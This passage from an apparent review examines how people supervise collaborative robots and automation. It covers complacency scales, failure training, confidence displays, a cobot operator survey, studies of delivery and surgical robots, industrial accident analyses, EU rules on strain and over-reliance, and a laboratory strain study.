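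A questionnaire from the 1990s asked mainly about trust in particular machines, some of which, such as video recorders, are now obsolete. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, wrote ten new statements and tested them with 475 people online. The answers divided the statements into two groups of five. One group is about using automation to reduce one's workload (for example, "Automation should be used to ease people's workload"), and the other is about monitoring (for example, "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time").

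Participants also said how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they were very busy. People who thought monitoring was less necessary said they would do less of it (correlation −0.38). The paper describes the direction of this relationship inconsistently, but only this direction fits the wording of the questions. Attitudes to using automation to reduce workload were almost unrelated to intended monitoring (−0.07).

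General trust in machines was also a weak predictor (−0.15), so people can apparently trust machines and still intend to check them. Expecting automation to perform well was a slightly better predictor (−0.25).

These are all answers about imaginary situations, and the best predictor measured almost the same thing as the outcome. Someone who says that monitoring is a waste of time will naturally say they would do less of it. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against real behavior, for example with eye tracking. Until someone does that with robots, a factory would have little reason to use the scale to choose who supervises the arm.

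The work situation may affect complacency more than personality does. Merritt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people became more complacent about monitoring consistently reliable automation, but only when they had other tasks to do. The pump assembler has to drive screws while watching a nearly perfect robot arm, which is the situation where complacency is most likely.

### Keeping people's attention on the robot

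Showing workers the robot's failures during training can keep them alert. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with a simulated process plant, people who had seen an automated adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. This fits the wider finding that people often miss an automated system's first failure but detect later ones better.

The fire experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since people followed a robot they had just seen fail. *The Development of Overtrust* cites it as evidence that even explicit demonstrations of a robot's limits don't prevent over-trust. But seeing a robot get lost on the way to a meeting room doesn't teach people how to recognise a wrong exit. Useful training at the pump bench would show workers the crooked seals they will later have to find, as they look from where the workers stand.

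Experiencing errors doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust rose even after a block in which the robot gave false cues about where it would move. Workers therefore probably need to have errors pointed out to them.

Failure training also adds to the worker's load if it works. In the checking model, a worker who learns that the arm fails once an hour rather than once every 100 hours should devote ten times as much attention to checking it. The effect of the training may also fade after weeks without an error. To prevent this, a factory could occasionally plant a crooked seal and tell the worker if they missed it, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The worker would then have to stay vigilant, which can be tiring even when little happens.

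A robot could instead report how confident it is that it placed each part correctly, so that the worker knows which parts to inspect. With the less reliable arm, a worker who inspects 100 of the day's 1,000 parts catches about two of the 20 misplaced ones. If the arm reports low confidence in 60 parts, including 15 of the misplaced ones, the worker can catch those 15 by inspecting only those 60, and the 40 fewer inspections reduce the worker's load.

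The worker may miss the other five, because there is now less reason to inspect parts that the arm reports as certain. The circuit-board experiment suggests this could happen. Red marks showed people where the robot had found defects, which implied that unmarked areas had none, and people who saw the marks missed more of the unmarked defects. The result would be worse if the arm's confidence were unrelated to its errors, because the 60 doubtful parts would then contain only about one of the 20 misplaced ones.

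Reviews have found that displaying an automated system's reasoning and uncertainty can improve situation awareness and help people recover from failures. Most of this research concerns on-screen tasks, such as managing several drones, so it doesn't show how well a worker would use a confidence display while driving screws.

Messages from the robot also take time to absorb. Nayyar and colleagues compared a one-sentence explanation with a much longer one describing what the robot knew about the building. With the longer version, no more people followed the robot, and the evacuation took about seven seconds longer. A confidence display at the bench should probably be no more than a light beside the fixture. A robot can also direct attention to its work by asking questions it doesn't need answered, but these have had mixed effects on awareness and load.

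Changing the layout of the work may not be enough to prevent complacency. Merritt and colleagues mention two attempts to do this on computer tasks by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and both failed. Moving the fixture closer to the pump would make each check easier, but the worker might still pay little attention to what they see.

Another option is to leave more of the job to the worker. The 2014 meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in decisions when they need to be able to take over after a failure. For inspection, the worker could judge each seal before seeing the robot's verdict. The robot's marks then couldn't influence where the worker looked first, and each might catch errors the other missed. But the worker would have to inspect every seal without the robot's help, which would remove most of the reduction in load that the robot might offer.

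## Evidence from workplaces

People who have worked beside a cobot for years have had time to learn what it gets wrong, but few of the studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed clearly included them. Workplace research partly fills this gap, but it relies mostly on questionnaires, interviews and accident reports, which don't show how often people look at a robot.

### A survey of cobot operators

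In *The Relationships of Human-Cobot Interaction Fluency with Job Performance and Job Satisfaction*, Paliga (2023) surveyed 200 people who worked with cobots every day. On average, they were 38 years old and had worked with robots for 6.3 years. The longest reported experience was 35 years, which is longer than cobots have existed, so some people must have counted ordinary industrial robots.

In the survey, operators rated 12 statements from 1 to 7 to measure fluency, or how smoothly a person and a robot work together. Some of the statements, such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time", come close to measuring how competent the robot seems. Operators also rated their own job performance, creativity, satisfaction in working with the cobot, and willingness to help colleagues beyond their formal duties (citizenship behavior).

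In this survey, workload means the pace and amount of work, not cognitive load. For example, one question was how often the job requires people to work very fast.

Operators who reported more fluency also reported better job performance (a correlation of 0.83) and more satisfaction (0.89). The second correlation is close to the maximum of about 0.93 that the reliability of the two scales allows, so the scales may partly measure the same thing, such as a general liking for the job.

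The link between fluency and citizenship behavior was weaker among operators with more work. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, F for fluency and W for workload, Paliga's estimates give:

citizenship behavior = 0.72F + 0.20W − 0.19FW

Each extra unit of fluency went with 0.91 more units of citizenship behavior among operators whose workload was one standard deviation below average, 0.72 among those with average workload, and 0.53 among those one standard deviation above. From low to high workload, the links with creativity (0.85 to 0.48) and satisfaction (0.98 to 0.73) also weakened. The drop for job performance, from 0.86 to 0.76, wasn't significant.

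The table shows the citizenship behavior that the equation predicts for operators one standard deviation above or below average on each measure. These predictions do not match Paliga's suggestion that a heavy workload leaves operators too tired to take full advantage of a cobot that works smoothly with them.

| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| High fluency | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Low fluency | −1.11 | −0.33 |

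When fluency was high, workload made almost no difference to citizenship behavior. When fluency was low, busy operators still reported fairly normal citizenship behavior, while less busy operators reported very little. This is why the link between fluency and citizenship behavior was weaker among busy operators. The estimates for creativity and satisfaction follow the same pattern. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that heavy workloads cancel the benefits of working fluently with a cobot.

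Everyone answered the survey only once, so it can't show what causes what. A smooth cobot might improve people's work, skilled operators might get more out of any cobot, or good maintenance might help both the cobot and the work. The survey also can't show how opinions changed over time, and Paliga didn't compare new operators with experienced ones.

The performance scores are also the operators' own opinions. A pump assembler who never looked at the fixture could honestly report smooth teamwork and excellent work even if the seals were crooked.

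### Watching robots in factories, streets and hospitals

Interviews can reveal things that a fixed questionnaire leaves out, but interviews about cobots in factories have mostly covered topics other than cognitive load. In *Robots as a Place for Socializing*, Cheon, Schneiders and colleagues (2022) interviewed six operators at a Danish manufacturer about how cobots affected social life at work. In *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, Cheon, Schneiders and Skov used 115 company case studies and 14 interviews to examine what people in industry mean by collaboration. For a doctoral thesis, Trinkwalder (2025) did 27 interviews and eight observations at a healthcare company in Germany to find out what makes workers accept cobots.

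EU-OSHA developed 11 workplace case studies, each based on interviews with up to five people, including operators, managers and safety engineers. Companies that let researchers in may be those where the robots have worked well.

Interviews are also limited as evidence about supervision because people can't describe errors they didn't notice. A factory worker who missed defects might still honestly report searching hard, as people did in the circuit-board experiment.

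For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), researchers walked alongside delivery robots in a district where more than 20 of them served restaurants, offices and apartment towers. They spoke to over 30 people who regularly shared the space with the robots, such as delivery riders and sanitation workers. The robots looked autonomous, but field operators walked behind them and stepped in when they failed. Store staff described constant pressure.

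In this case, the robot's apparent autonomy was a poor guide to how much supervision it needed. An operator's supervision could make the robot appear to passers-by to be managing alone. The operator, who walked behind it and had seen it fail, had less reason to be impressed. Experiments in which strangers rate a robot from a video may therefore reflect the impressions of passers-by better than those of supervisors.

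In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon steers the robot's arms from a console, while a team at the bedside works next to the arms. The bedside team has to keep track of a machine that other people control, even though it isn't autonomous. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, the surgeon can handle more instruments with the robot, which leaves the bedside team with less to do and can cause them to disengage. Collisions between a robot arm, the assistant's arm and the patient are common, and an alert team can deal with problems sooner.

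The bedside team's attention seems to drift because the team has less to do, not because the robot appears intelligent. This is compatible with the underload hypothesis.

Surgeons can also lose track of the room when they concentrate on the console, and this may happen more while they are still learning. Practice could then improve supervision by freeing some of their attention. But the bedside team's problem is having too little to do, and practice might make that worse.

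### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have begun to work in car factories. *ROSA* (2026) mentions that Figure AI has deployed humanoids at BMW for tasks including handling sheet metal, and according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Apptronik agreed to pilot its Apollo humanoid at Mercedes-Benz. The companies say humanoids in manufacturing do short tasks in shifts of up to ten hours, but they don't disclose how often a person had to intervene.

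The length of a robot's shift is a poor measure of the work of supervising it unless we also know how often it needed help. A humanoid could need help five times in ten hours, or 200 times. If each intervention takes two minutes, someone spends ten minutes helping in the first case and nearly seven hours in the second.

These robots would be a good test of whether appearance affects supervision, since they look far more human than the ones in most of the experiments. Students felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a robot that had a face and clothes. The effect may be weaker in workers who have to answer to an employer for damaged car parts, and workers may also stop noticing a humanoid's shape after a few weeks. Both possibilities are guesses, because nobody has measured how workers watch these machines.

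Some companies are trying to have robots request help so that workers don't have to watch them constantly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an Amazon picking robot that requests help from workers with items it can't handle. *ROSA* envisages a robot factory where operators step in when a robot can't complete an action, is uncertain or reaches a dangerous state. This could reduce load considerably, but only for failures that the system detects, which would exclude an arm placing a seal upside down and registering success.

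### What accident reports show

*Degraded situation awareness in a robotic workspace* (2021), by Camblor and colleagues, analysed 45 industrial accidents involving robots, using a French database of accident investigations. The researchers checked each report for eight common reasons why people lose track of a situation, such as information overload, stress and attention fixed on one thing, which the human-factors specialists Endsley and Jones call "demons". The researchers then linked these to the worker's interaction with the robot or with the surroundings.

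Five of the eight appeared in the reports, mostly where a worker had failed to perceive something, rather than failed to understand it or foresee what came next. The two that most affected workers' awareness were errant mental models and being out of the loop. An errant mental model is a wrong idea of how a system works or what state it is in. A person is out of the loop when automation leaves them unaware of what it is doing.

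The published summary doesn't give the share of accidents in which a worker misjudged the robot. The closest figure comes from a related analysis, *Analyse de Risques en Robotique*, in which Fage and Salotti (2020) found that three of the demons were together involved in 90% of 44 accidents. They gave no separate figure for wrong mental models. Both analyses used French records, so they probably share many accidents.

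Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, examined 262 reports and linked human errors to the robot errors that occurred in the same accidents. Misjudging whether the robot was active was among the human errors linked to the most kinds of robot error, with nine. Because this figure counts kinds of robot error rather than accidents, it doesn't show how common the misjudgment was.

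In the most common combination, the worker hadn't properly locked off the power and the robot couldn't detect people and stop. Typically, the worker entered the robot's cell and the robot kept moving or started again. The robot had often looked inactive beforehand.

In these cases, workers thought the robot was switched off or had finished. They could have made the same mistake about a conveyor, and it didn't come from overestimating the robot's intelligence. A cobot that pauses to plan its next move could cause the same mistake, and a light showing that it is still active would probably help more than making it look less intelligent.

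Some anecdotal evidence suggests that workers can expect too much of a robot. In the trade magazine ISHN, a safety specialist recalls investigating accidents around early production robots (*Automation doesn't replace the need for vigilance*). The arms only followed their programs, but workers sometimes acted as though the robots could watch out for them. This belief would make an intelligent-seeming arm dangerous, although one person's recollection can't establish how many workers held it or whether it caused their injuries.

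Accident reports also cover only part of a supervisor's work, and leave out errors such as missing a crooked seal during normal production. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, found that most robot accidents were crushing injuries and collisions during maintenance or abnormal operation. Guo and colleagues took 200 of their 262 reports from that study, so the two studies aren't separate evidence.

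The accident reports leave out cases where somebody misjudged a robot and nothing happened. Suppose that in 100 of 250 accidents, a worker had wrongly assumed the robot was stopped. That mistake would be extremely dangerous if workers made it once a year, but usually harmless if they made it every day. The reports also lack the detail needed to explain why people made their mistakes, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

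### Rules on mental strain and over-reliance

European law covers mental strain and over-reliance in separate laws. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to minimise the psychological stress of operating a machine, as the older Machinery Directive already does. It adds that safety measures must take account of stress from interacting with a machine in a shared space, and that machines with self-evolving behavior must, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do in a way that operators understand. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, but an arm that uses AI only to choose seals may not count as high-risk. The Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November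 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the current timetable. ISO 10218:2025, the revised safety standard for industrial robots, is voluntary and deals mainly with physical hazards such as collisions, so workers could still fail to notice the mistakes of a robot that meets it.

### A construction task in a university laboratory

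Even research aimed at a particular industry often takes place on a campus. In *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) studied prefabricated construction, in which factories make parts of buildings for assembly elsewhere. They ran the study in a university laboratory with 16 people recruited on campus, none of them construction workers. The participants were 23 years old on average, and ten had never worked with a robot.

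Each participant built wooden wall panels in two one-hour sessions, with a half-hour rest between them. In one session, a robot arm placed some of the timber and drove some of the screws. In the other, it stood nearby without moving. Half of the participants started with the active robot.

People worked in six-minute cycles. For two minutes, they searched a computer screen for plus signs among short lines. For the other four, they built the panel while repeatedly subtracting seven from a three-digit number. After each cycle, they rated their mental effort from 0 to 150.

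Average mental effort rose from about 40 to 56 over an hour of work. With the active robot, it rose 0.069 points a minute faster, a difference of about four points over the hour. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify a reliable effect of the robot on physical strain, which varied mainly between individuals.

A four-point difference is small on a 150-point scale, and the evidence for it is modest. The reported p-value of 0.039 is for any effect of the robot, on either the starting level or the rate of increase. The analysis also treats ratings from the same hour as more independent than they probably were, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

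Coordinating with the arm might explain the extra effort. Supervising it is a less likely explanation, because the arm repeated preprogrammed movements and the search for plus signs was unrelated to its work. In the pump example, the equivalent of that search would be the assembler inspecting somebody else's seals on a monitor.

Recovery during rest was fast. The average rating followed this curve, where t is minutes of rest:

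effort = 9.3 + 47.5e^(−0.21t)

People's ratings of their strain start at about 57 and fall to about 15 after ten minutes of rest. If people recover similarly from supervising a robot, short breaks could relieve much of the strain. But people may feel rested before they can concentrate fully again, and the researchers measured only how they felt.

### Exposure, stakes and skill

Most of the experiments lasted between a few minutes and two hours, while the operators in Paliga's survey had an average of six years' experience. In the construction study, mental effort was already about ten points lower overall in the second hour than in the first, but it rose faster, by an extra 0.21 points a minute. That is three times the extra increase with the active robot. An effect that researchers find in someone's first hour could therefore disappear or grow well within the first month.

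The stakes are also lower in a laboratory. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025), 40 students assembled small batches of keyboards, first by hand and then with a cobot. A member of the research team played the foreman, and students who handed in a faulty keyboard got it back once for repair. Some students could also change the cobot's speed and choose which tasks it did.

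Most students with such choices used them, which often made the work faster and more motivating. But production often became less reliable, and some students' answers suggested problems such as complacency or poor situation awareness. In a real factory, a faulty product can lose the company a customer, so workers might check more carefully. But they may also have a quota, which is a reason to check less. The accident reports show that some people enter a cell with the power on despite the risk of serious injury.

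Skill probably matters most for the manual task. A beginner has to look at each screw, whereas an experienced assembler may drive it largely by feel and have time to watch the robot arm. Laboratory studies with beginners could therefore overestimate the load of doing both at once. They could also underestimate how well experienced workers catch errors. But experience with an arm's mistakes helps only while the arm keeps failing in the same way, and after a software update an experienced operator may look for the wrong mistakes.
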